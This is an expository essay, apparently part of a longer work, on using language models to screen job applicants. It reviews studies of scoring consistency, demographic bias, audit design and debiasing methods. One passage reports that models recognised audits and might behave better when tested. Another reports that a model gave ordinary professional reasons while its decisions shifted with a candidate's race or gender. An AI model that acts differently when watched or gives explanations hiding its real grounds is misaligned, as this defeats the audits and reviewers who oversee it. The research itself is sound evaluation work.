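Part of the case for written criteria comes from research on people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judgements with simple formulas that used the same information. One kind used weights learned from known outcomes, which were tested on cases not used to fit them. Another put all the measures on a common scale, counted each in the direction a person would expect (higher test scores are better, for example), and added them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

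| Prediction | Average judge | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 graduate students, from 10 measures (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 graduate students, from 3 measures | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

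Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Learned weights beat equal weights only in the largest dataset, the psychiatric patients, which had 78 patients for each test score. According to Dawes, learned weights may need 15 or 20 cases per measure before they do better than equal ones. The 0.19 figure for the Oregon admissions committee is unreliable because it comes from only 23 students.

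Exact weights matter much less than which criteria the employer includes and whether each counts for or against the applicant, as with the career gap. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. An employer therefore needn't worry much about whether a criterion deserves a weight of 2 or 3.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing and coding relevant information but bad at combining it. In a study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the doctors' coded features did.

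He also describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry, in which each side argued for its preferred bullet. Researchers asked the policymakers which qualities mattered to them and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each one. They added the ratings with equal weights, and the city adopted the bullet with the highest total. The payroll procedure divides the work similarly, with the language model in the experts' place.

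These comparisons measure accuracy, not fairness, and outcomes such as the faculty ratings could be biased themselves.

Structured interviews apply the same principle. Every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and interviewers score each answer on a scale they agreed on beforehand. Personnel psychologists have generally found that these interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones.

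Fixing the criteria early might also stop evaluators from redefining merit to suit a candidate they already prefer. In experiments Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2005, people evaluated men and women for jobs such as police chief. When the candidate was a man, participants considered the strengths he had more important to the job, although gender did not change how they described a candidate's strengths. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to criteria before learning the candidate's gender.

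In 2020, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated key parts of the original research with a larger sample. In *Creative destruction in science*, they reported nearly the reverse of the original pattern, with male evaluators favouring female candidates, especially if the experiment had made the men feel objective. Female evaluators showed some bias against female candidates, but that result depended on the method of analysis. The team did not repeat the commitment experiment, but if the original bias doesn't reliably appear, a small, old experiment in which commitment removed it is weak evidence for hiring today.

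Better evidence for committing to criteria in advance comes from a study by Ebersole, which Tierney and colleagues also reanalysed. Participants read about research comparing day care with care at home. They tended to reject a study's methods if its results contradicted their beliefs, unless they had said which research method they trusted before seeing any results. Judging research differs from judging applicants, but the result does support settling the standard first.

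### The weights behind an overall verdict

A language model may combine information more consistently than people do. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues tested how Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judges freelance software developers. The researchers, who work for the freelance marketplace Malt, created 10,800 fictitious profiles by combining every value of attributes such as skills, experience, reputation and daily rate. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 pairs, and asked the model to rate the probability of a hire on a ten-point scale. The model scored every pair three times, and its scores varied for only 2.5% of the pairs.

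The attributes varied independently, so a regression could estimate how much each one changed the score. A weighted sum of them accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The overall verdict was therefore close to the formula above, except that no employer had chosen the weights.

Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points relative to a strong candidate who matched the project, and having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.19. Unrelated technical skills lowered it by 0.69, and preferring remote work for an on-site project lowered it by 0.50. First names that suggested a woman or an Arabic man changed the average score by less than 0.01, although some of the other weights differed slightly between groups.

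The penalty for low prices is harder to defend. The projects offered €400 a day, and developers lost points whether they asked for less or more. In its explanations, the model wrote that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", even though every profile stated the person's experience. Someone might also charge less because they urgently need work. Like the career-gap rule, this penalty could disadvantage people for reasons unrelated to their ability, but no one had written it down. Hoffmann and colleagues found it by running a very large experiment, which few employers would do before using a screener.

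The weights also depended on the form of the question. When the model ranked profiles side by side instead of scoring them separately, it relied more on matching skills and on social and demographic characteristics. The main results come from one model and one occupation in France, so other models may well use different weights. Employers therefore have a somewhat different reason from Dawes's for using explicit weights, because even a model that combines information very consistently may apply weights they would reject.

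### Whether models apply stated qualifications correctly

Explicit criteria are useful only if the model can tell who meets them. Castleman and colleagues tested this without using records of past job performance. They took 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from Greenhouse and used language models to extract the required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a model wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. The researchers created a weaker version by removing one to three of these, and a stronger version by adding one to three preferred qualifications. In each pair of résumés, one candidate had every relevant qualification the other had and at least one more, so it was clear which candidate was better qualified.

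Nine language models had to pick the better candidate or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés, and each range below covers the results for both sets.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% correct | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

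For the median model, 93% of the errors were abstentions, so most models seldom chose the weaker candidate outright. The harm from an abstention depends on what the employer does next. If a recruiter reads both résumés, the abstention takes some of the recruiter's time. If the software breaks the tie at random, the better candidate loses half of these cases.

When two candidates were equally qualified and differed only in signals of race or gender, the right answer was to abstain. With software-engineering résumés, GPT-5 abstained 98% of the time and the small Llama 3.1 8B only 18%. With nurse-practitioner résumés, GPT-5 abstained 84% of the time. Some models' responses described the candidates as equally qualified but chose one for "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. A reviewer who sees only the verdict and a fluent explanation could easily believe the explanation, which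 is another reason to require a quotation.

On anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum, which were less tidy, the models were correct 9 percentage points less often on average. They were right in 85% of cases where the candidates differed in educational credentials and 81% where they differed in soft skills such as curiosity. Rewording the prompt had only a modest effect, with an average standard deviation of about 4%.

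All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones did best, so today's leading models would probably score higher. But the test is easy in one respect, because one candidate is always at least as good as the other on every qualification, so the models never have to weigh more experience against a missing certificate. The models also compare whole résumés with a job description rather than scoring one criterion at a time.

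Few experiments have directly tested the form of the instructions. Roy and colleagues come closest, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs, where each résumé had a known pattern of required and preferred qualifications. Fifteen experts in the relevant fields reviewed the job descriptions and pairs of résumé variants. Four models then judged the same résumés in six ways: a yes-or-no decision, a rating on an ordered scale, a numerical score, a rubric of separate qualifications, a comparison of two candidates, and a ranked list.

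Numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than yes-or-no decisions did. Some of that advantage comes from the format, because an extra qualification can raise a score from 70 to 75 but leaves a "yes" unchanged. When a model compared two résumés, the order in which it saw them significantly affected which one it chose, which is a more worrying fault. Scoring each résumé on its own, as in the payroll procedure, avoids this problem.

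People still decide how detailed to make a rubric mostly from practical experience. The staff who scored the 1,200 personal statements found clear benefits from observable score levels but left a systematic study of wording to future work.

Different models can still disagree when given written criteria. Xu and colleagues had three language models judge the same Japanese résumés, and the final judgements differed for 39% of the résumés. GPT-5.2 was one of the stricter models, particularly on content and structure, so switching models could change who passes a fixed pass mark. Narrower criteria would probably reduce the disagreement, since "content" and "structure" leave a lot to interpretation. An employer can measure the effect of each model change by rescoring a fixed set of résumés.

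### A parallel from content moderation

Online platforms face a similar choice when they remove abusive posts. They can train a classifier on labelled examples, or give a model their written rules. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly available models built for the second approach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, each model takes a policy and a piece of content, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI found the approach especially useful when policies need to change quickly, when a platform has too few examples to train a good classifier, or when an explanation matters more than speed.

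OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test in which models received several policies at once and got credit only if they classified a text correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built from and 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. These figures look low partly because the test is strict. For example, if errors were independent, a model that got each of five policies right 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time.

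The safeguard models did much better on two public collections of text, where they had fewer rules to apply. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were about 83% on the first collection and 80% on the second, compared with about 80% and 81% for GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI trained the safeguard models to reason from whatever policy they receive, which made them better than the general model at applying one. A developer could in principle train a model to apply written job criteria more accurately in the same way, without teaching it whom any company hired in the past. The training examples would still need fair labels.

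OpenAI warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to interpret. A reviewer therefore has to check a decision against the policy and the content. The models also need a lot of computing power. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model should examine. An employer that copied this arrangement would need to check the faster classifiers for bias as well.

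Accuracy is the other limit. OpenAI has observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform the safeguard models, but it does not say by how much. A platform can produce such labels by paying trained reviewers to apply its policy to more posts. Employers seldom have comparable data; Li and colleagues started with only 2,617 interviews.

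## Biases a prompted model brings with it

A language model that has never seen an employer's records has still learned a great deal about people and jobs. It is first trained to predict text, which produces a base model that associates, for example, nursing with women. Post-training then uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to teach it to follow instructions and observe social norms. This stage can also create preferences the developer never intended, such as a slight tendency to choose applicants from one group.

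Written criteria limit the effect of these habits, but they seldom settle every case. Under the payroll rubric, an applicant who "was responsible for payroll at a small firm" might have worked alone or with help, so the model has to guess whether to give a score of 1 or 2, and may guess differently for a man than for a woman.

Vague criteria can be worse than none. For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) wrote pairs of job postings with the same title, promising "structured, bias-aware evaluation" in one version and asking for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style" in the other. Six small models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, rated how well each job suited candidates with identical qualifications. The wording about fit and polish had large negative effects on the scores of non-White candidates. The prompts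 stated each candidate's race outright, which real applications rarely do, and the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights. But "cultural fit" names no skill that a model could look for in a résumé, so race could plausibly influence the rating instead.

### Stereotypes before and after prompting

Steed and colleagues found that a company's fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model's biases. An employer that only writes prompts can't count on them to outweigh those biases in the same way, because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

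The Apple study *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of a model's gender bias remains when it receives a task in a prompt. The study used Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. The task came from WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she was running late". The model has to say whom the pronoun refers to. Grammar determines the answer in half the sentences. In the other half, including this example, the pronoun could refer to either person.

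The researchers calculated each model's gender bias for 40 occupations. If a model picks the mechanic in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", its bias for mechanics is +50 percentage points. They measured the biases first from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as a continuation of the text, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts. The two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference (the correlation was at least 0.97). In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but fell as low as 0.42 for nationality and 0.47 for sexual orientation.

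A high correlation means that the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same, but the biases themselves may have shrunk. If prompting had halved the bias for every occupation, the correlation would be 1. Llama 3 70B came close to this, with its average bias falling from 22% to 10%. The smaller Llama 3 went from 37% to 28%, and Falcon barely changed. The researchers also gave 100 worked examples that contradicted the stereotypes to the smaller Llama, concentrating on the occupations with the worst bias. This cut its average bias to 15%, but the correlation with the original pattern was still 0.91.

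Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. The same weights produced both measurements, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. The test also concerns pronouns, not applicants, and a model that assumes mechanics are men could still score a female mechanic fairly, or even generously.

### What post-training changes

Many recent models appear to favor women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models on hiring for 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. The post-trained models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and the newest date from 2025. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status in a short block near the top. A model read the job's requirements and two résumés with different qualifications, then had to choose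 one. It did this 70,800 times.

Because qualifications and group membership varied separately, the researchers could estimate the weight of each with the equation

log [P(choose A) / P(choose B)] = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position)

The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (β = 0.119, and e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). In a direct choice between two such candidates, they would pick the woman about 53% of the time. The models selected Black candidates 8% more often than matched White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those who reported no disability. Every post-trained model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. Some favoured disabled candidates, while others favoured those who reported no disability.

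Under this equation, a small preference matters most in close decisions. Adding 0.119 to the left-hand side raises a candidate's chance of winning by three percentage points when the candidates are evenly matched, but by less than one point when that candidate would already win 95% of the time. Clear criteria and good evidence therefore reduce the effect of group membership even when β stays the same.

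Missing evidence can have the opposite effect. Some résumés in the experiment had no work-experience section, which also left out the skills a candidate would have described there. Post-training introduced an extra penalty on these résumés for all three groups, lowering the odds of selection by about 6% for women, 5% for Black candidates and 7% for disabled candidates.

To find out where the preferences came from, Wang and colleagues compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the base models chose almost at random, so neither qualifications nor group membership had much effect on their choices.

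Post-training also increased the weights on qualifications, by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weights on gender and race grew by roughly 10% to 50%, and the weight on disability shrank. The base models may also have held stronger associations than their near-random answers showed. Sivakumar and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.98 between the biases of base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral and Falcon on the pronoun task. Post-training seems to have left stereotypes about occupations largely in place while adding preferences about whom to hire.

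Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fares worst because it is neglected in post-training data. They examined 110,295 safety examples used to train Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data are public. Conversations arguing for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on data from one model family.

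The models look much better than human employers on race and disability. The human figures below come from a meta-analysis of 169 correspondence studies from 2005 to 2020. The model figures are averages across the 20 post-trained models, so the advantage for Black candidates is 9% here but 8% when all the decisions are pooled.

| Matched candidates | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
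| Women, compared with men | 4% more positive responses | selected 13% more often |
| Black, compared with White | 32% fewer | 9% more often |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% less often |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Employers in the experiments inferred race from names and could call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose between two people whose race was stated. The size of the human bias also varies between experiments. In a large experiment at Fortune 500 companies, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer callbacks than white applicants.

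Post-training may also disadvantage older applicants, a group Wang and colleagues did not study. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of ten open models released in 2025 or later, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Each model chose between two candidates for a job, and the researchers changed one candidate's name and graduation year to signal race, gender and age. On average, post-training lowered the callback rate for older candidates by 3.6 percentage points relative to younger ones. Eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates, while Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5 shifted slightly in their favor. IBM's Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap against older candidates after it.

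The shifts towards Black and female candidates were smaller (1 to 1.5 points) and less consistent. The shift on race disappeared when the researchers left out two models whose base versions had strongly disfavoured Black candidates. Their work is therefore only weak evidence that post-training generally creates a preference for Black applicants, at least when a name is the only sign of race.

### The same rejection from every employer

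Suppose ten employers each interview 40% of their applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. If all ten use the same model with the same criteria, 60% of applicants get no interviews and the other 40% get ten. The average applicant gets four interviews in both cases, but in the second, a single mistake by the model can cause all ten employers to reject someone.

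This harm is separate from the amount of bias at any one employer. Human discrimination varies between employers, and in the Fortune 500 experiment a minority of companies accounted for much of it. Someone who meets a prejudiced manager at one company can apply to another, but if both companies use the same model, the second application faces the same bias. A supplier that deploys one outcome-trained model to all its clients creates this risk too.

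Bone and colleagues measured how often different models reject the same people. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models gave that person less than a 50% chance of beating the same rival. If each model had decided by tossing a coin, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The base models excluded 5.6%, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%.

Most of that rise is probably not bias, because post-trained models pay more attention to skills, job titles and degrees. They therefore agree more about who is the better match, and a weaker candidate can reasonably lose every time. Differences between demographic groups are harder to justify, because the researchers gave each group the same set of qualifications. Post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of age, race and gender, the rates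 ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

All ten models in the experiment received the same prompt and compared the candidate with the same rival. Real employers would write different criteria and have different applicants, which should make their decisions less alike. But many employers may use the same model, and two copies of one model will agree more often than two models from different developers.

### Why audits disagree about who benefits

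Some audits find that language models favour White men, others that they favour Black women, and others find no difference. The age of the model explains part of this disagreement. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested each model on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in having a Black- or White-sounding name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White-sounding names. No later model in the study significantly favoured White-sounding names. Some showed no clear gap, and others favoured Black-sounding names by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. However, GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from 2023, so the apparent reversal between generations depends on a single older model.

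Not all newer models behave like GPT-5.4-mini. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with twelve pairs of male and female names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the five, scored the female versions significantly higher, as did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The average advantage was 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Roy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B with Indian surnames, and found that résumés with surnames associated with protected castes and tribes did not score significantly differently from the others. Scores for an individual résumé could still vary widely by surname, in both directions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gave one surgeon's résumé 30 out of 100 under one surname and 70 under another.

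How a question is asked can matter as much as which model is used. Suppose a model slightly prefers one of two equally qualified candidates. They may both get 80 out of 100 if the model scores them separately, but if it has to pick one, the slight preference can decide every comparison. Even a preference that has nothing to do with race can then look like discrimination. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), seven of nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons when the prompt allowed it. When the prompt forced a choice, candidates from other ethnic backgrounds appeared to have an impact ratio of 0.39 against an Anglo candidate, far below the four-fifths threshold, but this disparity disappeared when ties were allowed. The forced choices also depended heavily on which candidate was presented first.

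Order effects like these can obscure the differences an audit is meant to detect. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, two of the four models chose the better-qualified candidate less than half the time when that person's résumé came first. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also identified obvious audits almost every time. If a model behaves better when it identifies a test, an audit could miss bias that appears in ordinary use.

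These results are a good reason to distrust audits that force a model to choose between identical résumés. The studies by Wang and Bone and their colleagues also forced a choice, but their candidates had different qualifications, and the researchers randomised or balanced the order. Employers also face a forced choice when they have one interview slot and two equal candidates. If they let the model decide, a preference that seemed to be an artefact of the audit can affect who gets interviewed.

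Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five older models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimate a salary for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the men, whereas models choosing whom to interview usually favor women. A model could therefore help a woman get an interview and then recommend paying her less. Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the men's versions described a "technical lead" and the women's a "people manager". With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

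Finally, a model may respond differently to an explicit statement of race, a name and a hobby, and those responses may change when the prompt looks more like a real hiring task. Several methods of removing bias appear to work only in simple tests.

### Telling the model not to discriminate

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With these instructions added to a plain hiring prompt, and résumés that differed in the candidate's name, all the models tested had race and gender gaps close to zero.

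The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the instructions against bias. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White ones. The gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. Models also favoured women over men, generally by a smaller margin. Deleting the phrases that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the results.

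Other details changed the gap in ways that would be hard to predict. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the bias in the three commercial models, but the bias returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, possibly because a stricter standard turns more candidates into close calls, where a small preference can change the outcome. The largest gaps averaged about 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 with particular ones.

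Hoffstedde and colleagues got a similarly poor result in Japanese. They told the models to disregard the candidate's name, not to infer gender from it, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. Across the five models, the instructions did not meaningfully reduce the advantage for women. The gap narrowed somewhat in GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek, and widened in Llama 3.3.

More elaborate prompts have worked for some models. Sivakumar and colleagues tried replacing gendered words with neutral placeholders, then asking the question again with the original words. This reduced the smaller Llama 3's average bias on the pronoun task from about 27% to 6%. In the other three models, the biases measured with this method still correlated at 0.88 or higher with the original biases. Asking the smaller Llama to reconsider its first answer made its bias slightly worse.

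An employer could reasonably include an instruction against discrimination, since it takes little effort to add. But these experiments give no reason to rely on that instruction without testing the complete prompt, including the company description and the selection rate the employer intends to use.

### Asking for reasons

Requiring a model to explain its choice might make it less likely to prefer one candidate without good reason. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. The models compared two résumés in one task and scored each résumé from 1 to 100 in the other. In the scoring task, the researchers recorded how often each demographic group reached the top score for a job. They ran both tasks with and without asking the model to explain its answer in two or three sentences.

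On average, explanations slightly increased the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups, from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the top scores. Some models improved and others got worse, and tests for a consistent direction of change were not significant. The experiment is weak evidence that explanations do harm, but it shows that an employer can't count on them to help.

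A reviewer who reads the model's explanations may not find the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender and gave ordinary professional reasons for both decisions.

Neither experiment tested whether requiring a quotation for each score, as in the payroll procedure, reduces differences between groups.

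### Removing names and other clues

In the Japanese experiment, removing the candidate's name worked much better than telling the model to ignore it, and eliminated almost all of the advantage for women. This was nearly inevitable, because the male and female versions of each résumé differed only in the name. However, when a privacy filter replaced names with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the candidates.

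Tan and colleagues studied the clues to an applicant's identity that remain after an employer deletes names. They wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Mandarin and Hokkien, and another might list Malay and a kompang drum ensemble. Men's versions mentioned hobbies such as building computers, and women's mentioned baking. The researchers excluded jobs that required a particular language, so they treated all versions of a résumé as equally qualified.

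The models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender with high accuracy. They could infer ethnicity from languages alone, and gender from a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did best, and those with Malay or Indian markers did worst. Among the eight groups in the scoring task, Chinese men ranked 2.25 on average and Malay women 6.64.

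These résumés contained more stereotypical clues than most real ones would, so the gaps measure how vulnerable the models are, not how much discrimination occurs in Singapore. Some of the clues could also be relevant to a job, as a robotics club might be for an engineer. But in a further test of four models, the résumés differed only in the languages they listed, and the Chinese version won most often in all four.

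This pattern differs from the results of many American tests, in which models favored minorities. Post-training may have taught models to treat well-known American categories with care, without covering the languages and pastimes of Malay or Tamil Singaporeans. The experiment did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a Singaporean employer would learn little about these gaps from an audit that swaps American names.

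Even relevant information can reveal a person's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution such as Howard University or at a comparable university such as Georgetown. With a realistic prompt, models favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions. Before the model sees a résumé, an employer could remove such memberships, as well as any hobbies and languages that no criterion refers to. The university where someone earned a required degree would be harder to remove.

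### Changing the model's internal representations

A more technical approach leaves the résumé alone and removes information about race and gender inside the model. Karvonen and Marks altered the lists of numbers that represent the text in each layer of the model while it was reading a résumé:

1. They ran the model on artificial examples in which the same person appeared as Black or White, or as a man or a woman.
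2. They averaged the numbers for each group and calculated the difference. After some rescaling, this gave a direction u along which the model distinguished the groups.
3. They found the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. Whenever the model processed a real résumé, they moved its representation v to the midpoint.

For one attribute, the last step is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

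The product v · u measures how far the representation lies along the direction. If the product averages 4 for text about one group and 2 for text about the other, the correction sets it to the midpoint, 3, for every résumé. The rest of the representation stays the same.

This kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points in every test, including those with company descriptions and strict selection, and usually below 1. It also reduced the bias from alumni networks, although the researchers had found the directions using explicit signs of race and gender. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than half a percentage point for Mistral Small and Gemma 2, and by 3.7 points for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

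There is some independent evidence that a model's internal representation of a candidate affects its decisions. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three small models that distinguished experts from novices. Gemma 2 9B normally recommended hiring 78% of candidates, but only 53% when the researchers pushed its representations towards "novice". They also report that race and gender can shift a model's internal estimate of expertise even when its answers show no gap. The paper is inconsistent about whether those shifts are statistically significant, so the change in hiring rates is its stronger evidence.

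Editing a model's representations requires access to its weights, so Karvonen and Marks could do it only with openly available models. An employer that uses GPT or Claude through the developer's service cannot do it. Karvonen and Marks also did not include detailed job descriptions in their prompts, so their experiments do not establish how much bias would remain, with or without the correction, if a model scored one well-defined criterion at a time.

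## Retrieved context and past cases in the prompt

An employer can include retrieved documents in a screener's prompt alongside the résumé and criteria. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In hiring, these documents fall into three groups. Rules and job analyses describe the work, such as a payroll administrator's tasks. Evidence about the candidate includes certificates, work samples and references. Past cases are earlier applicants' files and outcomes, such as a callback or a rejection.

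### From a stored document to an answer

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, describe the usual sequence. In a screening system it would work like this:

1. **Index.** Software cuts the stored documents into passages, converts each passage into an embedding and saves it.
2. **Similarity search.** When an application arrives, the software converts it into an embedding too and finds the k stored passages closest to it.
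3. **Insertion.** The software pastes those passages into the prompt.
4. **Answer.** The language model reads the whole prompt and gives a score.

Each step in retrieving and using past cases can favour a group. If most of the stored files belong to men, the index is skewed before any search. The search can match people by gender as well as by experience, because embeddings keep traces of gender even after an employer removes names and pronouns. A woman's application may therefore bring up other women's files, along with their rejections. The order of the retrieved passages can also affect the answer, and the language model adds its own bias.

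*Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these effects with questions about historical figures. In a typical question, the model had to choose between a man and a woman who both qualified as a philosopher whose work had impact. About 25% of the stored biographies described women, but the search increased this imbalance, and its top result described a woman only 10% of the time. The model's choices largely followed the search results. Llama 3.1 8B chose the woman in 46% of questions without retrieval, 10% with the top result, and 17% with the top five.

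Retrieval also made models refuse less often. Without documents, Gemma 2 refused 97% of the gender questions and Mistral refused all of them. With a single document, Gemma 2 refused 15% and Mistral 1%. The researchers then varied which positions in the list held documents about women. Llama's answers depended most on the first documents and Qwen 2.5's on later ones, so the same search results could have a different effect after an employer switches models.

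### Why past outcomes bring the training problem back

Suppose the search step finds the ten past applicants most similar to a new one and marks each "called back" or "rejected". The simplest way to use them is to average their outcomes:

score = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_k) / k

Each Y is 1 for a callback and 0 for a rejection. This is k-nearest-neighbour prediction, a long-established form of supervised learning. It has no weights to fit, so the software keeps the records and averages the Y values of the nearest ones at query time. In *Study of the influence of a biased database*, Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) trained it and four other standard algorithms on simulated records of discriminatory hiring.

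With a large enough store, the nearest cases have almost the same features as the applicant. If k also grows, but more slowly than the store, the average approaches E[Y | X = x], the same callback rate that an outcome-trained model learns. Both methods therefore reproduce the recruiters' double standard.

In the earlier example of 500 qualified applicants from each group, recruiters called back 42% of the people with the irrelevant proxy and 56% of those without it. Ten retrieved applicants with the proxy would therefore include about four who got callbacks on average, and ten without it would include between five and six.

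Suppose the system recommends an interview whenever more than half of the ten retrieved cases got a callback. If the ten are a random sample of qualified applicants who match on the proxy, the system selects about 21% of people with the proxy and 54% of those without it. Overall, it selects 51% of group A and 27% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.54, compared with 0.22 for the trained model with a 50% cut-off. Retrieval does less harm here only because, in a sample as small as ten, the share of callbacks often differs by chance from the underlying rate. With 100 cases, the ratio falls to about 0.27.

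Showing only successful applicants doesn't solve the problem. In the example, 45% of qualified applicants had the proxy, but only 38% of those called back did, so fewer of the successful applicants shown resemble an applicant with the proxy. Using performance ratings would bring back the problem of selective labels.

### How closely models follow examples

A language model can use the written criteria and what it learned in training as well as the cases it receives, so its answer need not be an average of those cases and may follow them closely or hardly at all.

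Researchers can measure the influence of examples in a prompt by reversing their labels, so that positive reviews are marked negative, and checking whether the model does the same. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that 52–53% of small models' answers matched the reversed labels on two sentiment tests. Random guessing between two labels would match about half the time, so the examples disrupted the models' usual judgement without teaching them the new rule. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested could learn reversed labels from examples in tasks such as recognising hate speech.

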